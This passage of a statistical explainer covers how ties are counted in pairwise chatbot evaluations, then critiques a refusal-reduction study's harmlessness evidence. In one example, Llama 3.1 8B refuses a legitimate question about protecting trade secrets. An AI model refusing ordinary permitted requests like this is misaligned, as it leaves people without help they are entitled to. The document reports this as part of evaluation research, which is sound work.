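X won 20% of the votes, so ty/x = 4. Y won 10%, so tx/y = 9. Multiplying these equations gives t² = 36, so t = 6. Dividing the second by the first gives (x/y)² = 9/4, so x/y = 1.5.

Both models fit the votes perfectly, but Davidson's estimates that X is twice as strong as Y, while Rao-Kupper estimates that it is one and a half times as strong. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) attributes the difference to the models' starting points. Davidson required the ratio of wins to equal the ratio of strengths, however many ties there are. According to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), his model therefore splits into two separate parts, one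 for whether the vote is a tie and one for which side wins if it isn't.

Rao and Kupper's model cannot be split in this way. It is equivalent to assuming that a rater forms a rough impression of how much better one response is and votes for a tie unless that impression passes a threshold. When the threshold is high, only unusually strong impressions produce a win, and even a small real advantage for X makes such impressions much more common in X's favour than in Y's. The ratio of wins is then larger than the ratio of strengths. The two ratios are equal when there are no ties, and the ratio of wins approaches the square of the ratio of strengths as ties become very common. In the example, the ratio of strengths is 1.5, its square is 2.25, and the ratio of wins is 2.

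If raters had to choose, Davidson's strengths predict that X would win 67% of votes, and Rao-Kupper's predict 60%. If the raters who see no difference would guess, X would win 55%. A forced-choice subsample like the one described in the last section could show which figure is closest, although it would take about 400 votes to tell 60% from 67% reliably.

How ties are counted affects the gaps between systems on a leaderboard more than their order. If every system meets every other equally often, Davidson's model with a single v ranks them in the same order as Bradley-Terry with half-wins. Real leaderboards are less balanced, so the two rankings can differ. A single v also implies that the chance of a tie depends only on how close two systems are, but Tang and colleagues found that the prompt matters more than the gap in ratings. A harmlessness study should at least estimate v separately for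 ordinary and risky prompts.

A model designed to handle ties does not always fit better. In *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, Davidson's model fitted considerably worse than the three simple rules, to the researchers' surprise. The ties in that study were between algorithms with very close scores, not tie votes by people. The comparison may also have been uneven, because Davidson's model had to predict ties as well as wins.

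No single set of strengths can describe raters who prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, warn that Bradley-Terry scores can be biased in such cases. They propose estimating the probability of a win, loss or tie for each prompt, then calculating a ranking score, such as the average win rate, from those probabilities. Huang, Sun and Yang also count it as a contradiction if X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, but X beats Z. This is less worrying with human raters, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

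### How leaderboards count "tie" and "both bad"

People who analyse Arena votes treat the "both are bad" button in different ways. Suppose that 110 of the 210 ties in the example were ordinary ties and 100 were "both bad":

| Rule | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both buttons count as half a win | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| A tie counts as half a win, and "both bad" is left out | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| A tie counts as half a win, and "both bad" as a loss for both | 38.3% | 28.3% |
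| Both buttons are left out | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Moondra and colleagues left out "both bad" votes and counted a tie as half a win. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database of Arena votes, scores "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss. MPI-SWS's *Model Rankings* leaves ties out of its win rates and shows the number of decisive votes for each pair, so readers can see how much data each rate is based on.

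Arena has used Bradley-Terry. According to Tang and colleagues, it counted a draw as both a win and a loss, which narrows the gap between the two models' ratings. When the company, then called LMArena, released the code behind its leaderboards, it described a Bradley-Terry model and an extension for features such as writing style, but no separate model of ties.

Tang and colleagues tested whether a draw should move two models' ratings closer together. They went through three sets of Arena votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. Skipping the update after every draw made their predictions slightly more accurate, even though they still had to predict the draws. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, the rating system used in chess, and 1.1% for Bradley-Terry. On search questions, for example, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping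 the same number of updates at random made no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data. This is modest evidence that a draw is a poor indicator of whether two models are equally good. It may not apply to a leaderboard that fits all its votes at once, where a single draw cannot distort the ratings.

Since May 2026, some of the votes on Arena's leaderboards have come from people who could not record a tie. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site turns 10% of direct chats with one model into comparisons between two. Visitors can choose a response or skip, and Arena discards the skips. It corrects these votes for a bias towards the response on the left and for the advantage of models from the same company as the earlier replies, but neither correction concerns ties. If people skip when they see no difference, X would score 66.7% in direct chats and 55% in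 ordinary comparisons, and an equal mix would give 60.8%. A change in the mix of votes could therefore increase a model's lead.

Counting "both bad" as a loss records whether the responses were any good, but it makes scores from different years hard to compare. Under this rule, the rise in "both bad" votes that Chen and colleagues found would have lowered the average score of unchanged models by about 4 points. They correct for this by estimating each month's shift in voters' standards from pairs of other unchanged models and subtracting it. This reduced the average rise in "both bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

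Arena also uses "tie" to describe models whose confidence intervals overlap. Each model has its own rank, but Arena reports a range of ranks for these models. Two models can be tied in this sense even if no voter ever called a tie between them.

### When the raters tie with each other

A comparison can also end without a majority label, either because two raters disagree or because three raters cast one vote each for A, B and a tie. In the table of helpfulness votes used earlier to calculate kappa, the two raters split on 30 of 100 comparisons: ten between A and B, ten between A and a tie, and ten between B and a tie. The researcher chooses the rule for handling these splits.

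| Rule for a split pair | A | B | Tie | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the comparison | 35 | 25 | 10 | 30 |
| Record a tie | 35 | 25 | 40 | 0 |
| Let A or B beat a tie, and record A against B as a tie | 45 | 35 | 20 | 0 |
| Prefer A to B, and B to a tie | 55 | 35 | 10 | 0 |

Ties made up 20% of the votes, but the share of tie labels ranges from 10% to 40%. A reader who sees "40% ties" may think raters found the responses equally helpful, when in a quarter of those comparisons one rater chose A and the other chose B.

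*Whose Gold?* tested five such rules on MultiPref's pairs of experts and crowd workers. For each rule, it counted how often the experts' and crowd workers' labels differed and how often they had opposite winners.

| Rule | Labels differ | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B, and B to a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |
| Prefer A to a tie, and a tie to B | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| Prefer B to a tie, and a tie to A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
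| Use only comparisons on which both pairs were unanimous | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Record every split as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |

The lowest figure is low because of how splits are counted, so it is not evidence that the raters agreed well. When every split becomes a tie, the labels can name opposite winners only if both pairs of raters were unanimous. They did so in about 265 comparisons, which is 9.2% of the 2,885 where both pairs were unanimous and 2.5% of all 10,461. The highest figure is inflated because its rule turns some splits into wins. If the experts split between A and B while both crowd workers chose B, the rule records a win for A, which counts as a reversal even though the experts did not agree on A.

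Four of the five rules left the ranking of the six models unchanged. The fifth, which ranked A above a tie and a tie above B, changed the positions of four models. The paper attributes this to B winning far more often than A in this dataset. So an arbitrary rule can leave a small leaderboard unchanged, but a developer who uses the label on each comparison, for example to check an LLM judge, cannot assume that the labels are unaffected.

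Majority labels distort win rates even when no comparison is split. Suppose every rater in the 300-vote example has a 20% chance of choosing X, a 10% chance of choosing Y and a 70% chance of calling a tie on every prompt. With three raters per prompt, and three-way splits recorded as ties, about 87% of the labels will be ties, 10.4% will be for X and 2.8% for Y. X's decisive win rate rises from 67% to 79%, because a system needs two votes to win a label and Y seldom gets them. Researchers should therefore calculate win rates from the votes, and use majority labels only where they need one answer per comparison. In those cases, they should choose the rule for splits before seeing the results, and report how many labels it decided.

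### Ties in reward-model training

Developers who train a reward model often drop the ties, as Bai and colleagues did when they discarded the weakest preferences. The model then learns only from raters who saw a difference. If the 300 votes all concerned the same two responses, a reward model trained on the 90 decisive ones would learn a score gap of log 2, or 0.69. Because the other 70% of votes were ties, counting each tie as half a vote for each response would reduce the gap to 0.20. Reinforcement learning would then push the chatbot towards the preferred response less than a third as hard.

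A tie counted this way has a moderate effect on each training step. For the pair of responses that scored 2 and 1 in the earlier example, a tie pulls the scores together in proportion to 0.23, compared with 0.73 for a vote for B. If the scores are already equal, a tie changes nothing. Without ties, the training data does much less to keep a model from giving very different scores to responses that people consider equally good. Zhang and colleagues found this fault in a widely used reward model.

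A reward model can also use ties to infer the results of comparisons that nobody made. If raters strongly prefer A to C and call A and B a tie, B is probably better than C. *ResponseRank* makes the same argument about strong and slight preferences. In its simulations, a model that also learned from the strength of each preference, as indicated by simulated response times, needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The paper did not test tie votes, but a tie is a clear way for a rater to report a weak preference.

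Dropping ties also changes the mix of prompts. Easy and factual questions produce more ties, so the remaining data has a larger share of hard questions and questions of taste.

Developers who want to keep ties can count them as half-votes or use a training method that handles ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* derives versions of DPO from both the Davidson and Rao-Kupper models. Either way, developers should leave out "cannot tell" votes. "Both bad" votes can stay in a reward model's training data, since the model learns only relative scores.

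## What a result made up mostly of ties can show

Suppose a developer changes a chatbot to make it more helpful and wants to know whether it has also become more harmful. Raters compare the new version with the old one on 1,000 risky prompts. They call a tie on 950, and judge the new version's response more harmful on 30 and less harmful on 20.

Researchers use results like this to support four different claims, which need different evidence:

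| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "We detected no difference" | A test that found none, and the smallest difference it could reliably have found |
| "The new version is no worse" | A limit on how much worse it may be, set in advance, and a confidence interval that stays within it |
| "The two versions are equal" | The same, with a limit in both directions |
| "Both versions are safe" | A judgment of each response on its own, on enough prompts that could lead to harm |

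The tie rate of 95% is not enough for any of them.

### Harmlessness ties in the SHARD study

Manoranjan and colleagues designed SHARD to reduce refusals. In this method, a model rewrites a sensitive prompt to bring out a legitimate need, then revises its own response to meet that need. The researchers can then train the model on its revised responses. One prompt asked how to protect trade secrets "without anyone finding out". Llama 3.1 8B originally refused, while its SHARD response explained access controls and non-disclosure agreements. Neither response is harmful, so a tie on harmlessness is correct even though the SHARD response is more helpful.

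The researchers tested seven models on 939 prompts from the Do-Not-Answer dataset and 3,267 from LinguaSafe. Their LLM judge, Gemma 4 31B, rated over 90% of harmlessness comparisons as ties for every model on both datasets, and over 99% in nine of the 14 combinations of model and dataset. They concluded that SHARD "neither makes responses less safe nor introduces new harm".

The few decisive verdicts do not support that conclusion for every model. These are the results on LinguaSafe before any training. The last column is calculated from the published percentages, assuming each prompt is independent.

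| Model | SHARD less harmful | Tie | Original less harmful | Original's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 90.6% | 8.9% | 8.4 points (7.4 to 9.4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 96.1% | 3.8% | 3.8 points (3.1 to 4.5) |
| Mistral 24B | 0.6% | 97.3% | 2.1% | 1.5 points (0.9 to 2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 97.5% | 1.8% | 1.1 points (0.6 to 1.6) |
| Phi-4 | 0.1% | 99.6% | 0.3% | 0.2 points (0.0 to 0.4) |
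| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1 points (0.0 to 0.2) |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.0 points (−0.2 to 0.2) |

For Llama 3.3 70B, 96% of comparisons were ties. In the rest, Gemma chose the original response on about 124 prompts and the SHARD response on at most one. Two equally harmless systems would almost never produce that split, so by Gemma's standard, SHARD made this model slightly more harmful.

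On held-out prompts, Gemma rated the trained Mistral 24B less harmful than the original in 9.0% of comparisons and more harmful in 0.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.6% and 0.0%. The trained Mistral 7B still did worse than its original, with 3.7% of comparisons rating it more harmful and 0.6% less harmful. Overall, the trained models look better on harmlessness than the untrained method, and "no change" is a poor description of either.

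### How a judge that always calls a tie would score

These verdicts all depend on Gemma's ability to identify the more harmful response. To check this ability, Manoranjan and colleagues had three Mechanical Turk workers compare the SHARD and original responses for each of 50 LinguaSafe prompts. The workers lived in the US, the UK, Australia or New Zealand, had at least 5,000 approved tasks and earned $12 an hour. They could vote for either response or a tie.

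| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma matched the workers' majority label | 75.5% | 81.6% |
| Fleiss' kappa among the workers | 0.48 | Not given, and not marked as above 0.4 |

The percentages correspond to 37 and 40 matches out of 49, which fits the report that the workers split three ways on one comparison. With so few comparisons, the 95% interval for harmlessness runs from about 69% to 90%. Kappa falls when most votes are ties, so the missing mark for kappa doesn't prove that the workers were careless.

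A more serious problem is that a judge could have called every comparison a tie, without reading the responses, and might have scored just as well as Gemma. Its score would be the share of majority labels that were ties, which the paper does not report. But Gemma called ties on about 97% of LinguaSafe comparisons on average, so the two judges' verdicts would probably differ on only one or two of the 49.

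If Gemma chose a winner in only one comparison, the always-tie judge would have matched between 39 and 41 labels, or 80% to 84%. If Gemma chose a winner in five, about the number expected if Mistral 7B had written all the responses, the range would be 71% to 92%. In either case, a match rate of 81.6% is not evidence that Gemma can identify harm.

By the same arithmetic, the workers appear to have seen more differences than Gemma did. Gemma disagreed with nine majority labels. If it chose only one winner, it called at least eight of those nine comparisons ties when most workers had picked one response as less harmful. The workers would then have seen a difference in at least 16% of comparisons, against 2% for Gemma. They may have been wrong, so somebody should have read those eight pairs to check.

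LLM judges miss real differences in this way. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), language models compared passages that differed in relevance to a search query. They called ties between about 24% and 45% of the time, more often when the passages were closer in relevance, and seldom chose the worse passage. So a judge can be accurate when it picks a winner and still miss many differences.

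Manoranjan and colleagues also compared Gemma with two other judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5, on four of the models. On harmlessness, they agreed with Gemma 95% to nearly 100% of the time. Agreement this high is almost automatic when most verdicts are ties. For Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5.6 Luna matched Gemma 94.8% of the time, while a judge that always chose a tie would have matched Gemma at least 96.4% of the time.

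The helpfulness results are more informative. Agreement on helpfulness ranged from 74% to 92%, and the researchers who read the disagreements found that the other judges mostly preferred the same response as Gemma but called fewer ties. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support, reports a similar pattern. Pairs of LLM judges gave the same verdict 66% to 76% of the time, and 82% to 91% of the time when neither called a tie. A tie rate therefore depends partly on how readily the judge calls ties, and a developer could raise it by switching judges.

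A better check would report the judge's agreement with people separately for each human verdict. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this for votes for each of two models. This would reveal a judge that always calls a tie, because it would score 100% when people call a tie and 0% when they choose a winner. The check also needs enough decisive cases. For Llama 3.3 70B, researchers could have shown workers all of the roughly 124 prompts on which Gemma preferred the original, mixed with a similar number of ties.

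### Two responses can tie because both are harmful

Comparing two chatbots with each other cannot show that they are safe, even if the raters make no mistakes. If both chatbots give instructions for making a weapon, a tie is the correct vote. The earlier audit of Anthropic's data also showed that a response can win on harmlessness and still be harmful.

Drug regulators face the same difficulty. According to *Through the looking glass*, an article on clinical trials, the US Food and Drug Administration worries that two drugs may perform alike because neither works better than a placebo. A trial that compares only the two drugs with each other cannot rule this out.

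Manoranjan and colleagues recognised that ties alone could not show that SHARD's responses were safe, so they added three tests that did not depend on comparisons:

- **Llama Guard 3**, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, rated 91.5% to 100% of SHARD responses safe across six models. On the most severe LinguaSafe prompts, the range was 93.8% to 100%.
- **HarmBench** contains 400 requests for harmful behaviour. The trained models complied with between 0.25% (Qwen3.5 27B) and 38.8% (Mistral 7B) of them.
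- **XSTest** includes 200 prompts that a model should refuse. Five models refused 81.5% to 95.5% of them, and Llama Guard rated at least 97.5% of the remaining responses safe.

The researchers take these results as evidence that the tied responses were safe. That is reasonable for the two Qwen models, which did well on Llama Guard and complied with 1% or less of HarmBench requests. It is much less convincing for Mistral 24B, which complied with 28.5% of HarmBench requests. Llama Guard rated 8.5% of Mistral's SHARD responses unsafe, yet Gemma rarely rated them more harmful than the originals. Some of the unsafe responses therefore probably tied with originals that were just as bad, unless Gemma's and Llama Guard's criteria for harm are very different.

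Llama 3.3 70B complied with 24.3% of HarmBench requests, mostly because it complied with 69% of the copyright requests. The researchers attribute such weaknesses to the original models rather than to SHARD. That may be true, but it would only support the claim that SHARD is no worse than the original models, not that the responses are safe.

Clinicians' ratings show that relative and absolute results can differ widely. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 preferences from at least 736 clinicians, who also scored responses on harmlessness from −2 to +2. In 46% of the 5,162 comparisons with both preferences and scores for harmlessness, the preferred response scored no higher than the other. This alone is not alarming, because two harmless responses should get equal scores. It is more worrying that the most preferred model received a failing harmlessness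 score, −1 or lower, in 18.0% of its ratings. The second most preferred model failed in 7.2%. The models did not all face the same cases, so these rates do not show which is safer, but a preference ranking alone would have hidden the failures.

Researchers can also make a comparison closer to an absolute test by replacing one chatbot's response with a reference response they know to be harmless, such as a fixed refusal. A tie then means that the other response is about as harmless as the refusal. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a similar test that Anthropic ran on Claude 2, in which the model gave a response judged more harmful than the refusal on four of 328 prompts. However, a refusal can itself cause harm, as in the cleaning example, where it withholds a warning.

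### How much harm a clean result can rule out

If raters find no case in which the new version is more harmful, the true rate may still be above zero. Suppose the new version is worse on 6% of prompts. The chance that 50 randomly chosen prompts include none of these is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%. A clean result in 50 comparisons therefore can't rule out rates much below 6%. In general:

upper 95% limit ≈ 3 / number of comparisons

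| Comparisons, none worse | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 520 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

An upper limit of 0.3% still allows up to 3,000 worse responses in a million conversations like those tested. Kaur calculates that if the true rate is one in 1,000, a test with 520 prompts has a 59% chance of finding no worse responses. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 if the true rate is one in 10,000. Crowd workers can provide useful evidence about common harms this way, but testing for rare and catastrophic ones soon becomes too expensive.

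Kaur also argues against dismissing results that show no harm. If the harm would otherwise occur on 1% of prompts, finding no cases in 520 prompts is strong evidence that the rate is below 1%.

The limit depends on three further conditions:

The upper limit on the rate of harm depends on how often raters notice it. If they find no harm in 1,000 comparisons, the limit is 0.3% if they recognise every worse response and 0.6% if they recognise only half. If they always call a tie, regardless of harm, the result sets no limit.

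**The prompts must be independent.** Suppose the 1,000 prompts are ten variations on each of 100 templates, and results from the same template have a correlation of 0.1. By the earlier formula for effective votes, they are equivalent to about 526 independent prompts, and the limit is again roughly 0.6%. Kaur points out that the Claude 2 test sampled five responses per prompt but counted prompts, so readers cannot work out from its result of four in 328 what share of the 1,640 responses were worse.

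**The prompts must resemble those the result is meant to cover.** Finding no harm in answers about soup recipes puts no upper limit on the harm from answers about poisons. Kaur found that two well-known sets of harmful prompts differed considerably from 9,089 real user queries. The two sets may be closer to what attackers send, but there was no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

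A reported zero should also come with the total number of comparisons. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns that "0%" may be a rounded figure. In the SHARD results, 0.0% of 3,267 comparisons could mean one case. But Gemma rated 100.0% of the 939 Do-Not-Answer comparisons as ties for each Qwen model, and all of them must have been ties, because a single exception would have lowered the figure to 99.9%. Finding no exceptions in 939 comparisons sets an upper limit of about 0.3% on how often Gemma would rate the SHARD response more harmful on prompts of this kind.

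### Testing whether a system is no worse, or equal

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that two systems are equal. In the opening example, the new version lost 30 comparisons and won 20, which gives a z of 1.4, so the difference is not significant. But *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) stresses that such a result is not evidence of equality, because a study that is too small will also fail to find a difference.

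In a **non-inferiority test**, researchers assume that the new version is worse by at least a chosen margin until the data show otherwise. The margin is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the standard rule that the upper limit of the 95% interval for the difference must be below the margin.

In the example, the new version was more harmful in 3% of comparisons and less harmful in 2%, so it was worse by 1 point. The interval can be calculated from the shares of decisive votes:

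standard error = √[(0.03 + 0.02 − 0.01²) / 1,000] = 0.7 points

The 95% interval runs from 0.4 points better to 2.4 points worse. The new version therefore passes if it is allowed to be up to 3 points worse, but fails if the limit is 2 points. The share of comparisons that were ties is 95% in both cases.

An **equivalence test** requires the difference to be smaller than a chosen margin in both directions, which researchers usually check with a 90% interval. Two systems can pass this test and still differ detectably. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) called two models equivalent after people rated the sound they produced on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference, 0.002 to 0.229 points, excluded zero but lay within the margin of 0.25. Readers who disagree about the margin can reach a different conclusion from the same interval.

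*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) provides a good example of a safety test with a margin. Developers can speed up some language models by running only part of the network for each word. The researchers found that this made three models comply with more harmful requests, and they designed a fix. Before generating the responses, they planned a test on 889 new requests and set a margin of 3 points for the increase in harmful compliance. The increase was 5.8 to 21.4 points without the fix and 0.6 to 2.6 points with it. Two of the three models passed. The third model's increase was also below the margin, but it failed because the upper end of the interval around that increase was not.

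The results without the fix show that the test could detect a loss of safety. According to *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a study may miss a real difference because its sample is too small or because its method can't detect one. A larger sample fixes only the first problem. A rating study can check for the second by including a chatbot known to be more harmful. If raters call that comparison a tie 95% of the time as well, their other ties are weak evidence that the chatbots are equally harmless.

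With a 3-point margin, five models in the SHARD table would pass, and Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B would fail. This is only an illustration, because Manoranjan and colleagues did not set a margin and anyone choosing one now can see the results first. *PRISM* (2026) handled a similar situation well. A reviewer suggested a 7-point margin after the team had seen its main results. The researchers ran the test but labelled it exploratory, and noted that nobody had independently shown a 7-point difference to be negligible.

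Researchers who did not set a margin can report the smallest one their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the opening example, that margin is 2.4 points. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) describes newer methods for making valid claims when the margin depends on the data. These methods solve the statistical problem, but someone still has to decide how much extra harm is acceptable.

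That decision is harder for harm than for helpfulness. With a margin of 3 points, 30 rude remarks in 1,000 responses count the same as 30 dangerous medical errors. A single margin makes sense only if the harms are similarly severe, so a study that covers both kinds should test them separately. The margin should also be small compared with the share of prompts that could produce harm. If only 2% of prompts are risky, a chatbot can fail on all of them and still pass with a margin of 3 points.

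### How many votes a tie-heavy study needs

Power is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size. The earlier rule of thumb from *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, published in January 2026, is for 90% power:

n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4 × margin²) ≈ 2.63 / margin²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 1.28 from the 90% power. This is the preference margin, which is different from the margin researchers choose for a non-inferiority test.

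For a margin of 0.06, this came to about 731 decisive votes. If 70% of votes are ties, the study needs 731 / 0.30, or about 2,440 votes in total. If 95% are ties, it needs about 14,600. The paper therefore advises researchers who fail to detect such a small lead with 500 votes or fewer to attribute this to having too few votes, and not to treat it as evidence that the systems are equal.

Small studies with many ties may be unable to detect any difference between systems. If 50 comparisons produce 45 ties, only five decisive votes remain. Even if all five favour the same system, the two-sided p-value is 0.06, so no split of those votes can produce a significant result at the usual 5% level.

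Choosing riskier prompts can be a less expensive way to get enough decisive votes than hiring more raters. At the tie rates in the earlier example, 98% on ordinary prompts and 40% on risky ones, getting 731 decisive votes takes about 36,600 votes on ordinary prompts but only about 1,200 on risky ones. The result then applies to risky prompts, which are usually the focus of a harmlessness study.

Showing that a system is no worse by a fixed number of points can take far fewer votes. If the two systems are truly equal, the number of comparisons needed for 90% power is roughly:

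n ≈ 10.5 × share of decisive votes / margin²

If 5% of votes are decisive, the study needs about 580 comparisons for a margin of 3 points and about 5,250 for a margin of 1 point. Ties help here because they are evidence that differences are rare, provided the raters would have noticed them.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* also tested how its results changed when it kept ties instead of dropping them. Among pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, it took the margin at the 10th percentile to represent a difficult comparison.

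| Treatment of ties | Margin | Votes needed, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.133 | 186 |
| Half a vote for each model | 0.105 | 300 |
| Counted against the first-named model | 0.093 | 385 |

The paper concludes that including ties makes differences harder to detect, and that close comparisons need thousands of votes however ties are treated. The numbers it reports are about a quarter higher than the 149, 238 and 304 that its own formula gives for these margins, but they rise in the same way.

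Much of the rise from 186 to 300 is not a real loss of information, because the first figure counts only decisive votes and the second includes ties. Using the formula on half-votes also repeats the earlier mistake of treating ties as coin tosses. With a 70% tie rate and a preference margin of 0.06, the half-credit margin is 0.018, and the formula gives about 8,100 votes instead of the correct total of about 2,440.

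### Two ways to report the same result

Suppose the raters in the opening example also judged each response on its own and found 41 of the new version's 1,000 responses harmful. The developer had set a non-inferiority margin of 3 points before the study.

**Overstated:** "Raters found the two versions equally harmless in 95% of comparisons, which confirms that the update is safe."

A sound report of such a result might read: "On 1,000 risky prompts, raters found the new version more harmful in 30 comparisons, less harmful in 20 and tied in 950. It was therefore worse by 1.0 point (95% interval: 0.4 better to 2.4 worse), and the whole interval is within the 3-point margin we set in advance. But raters judged 41 of the new version's responses harmful."
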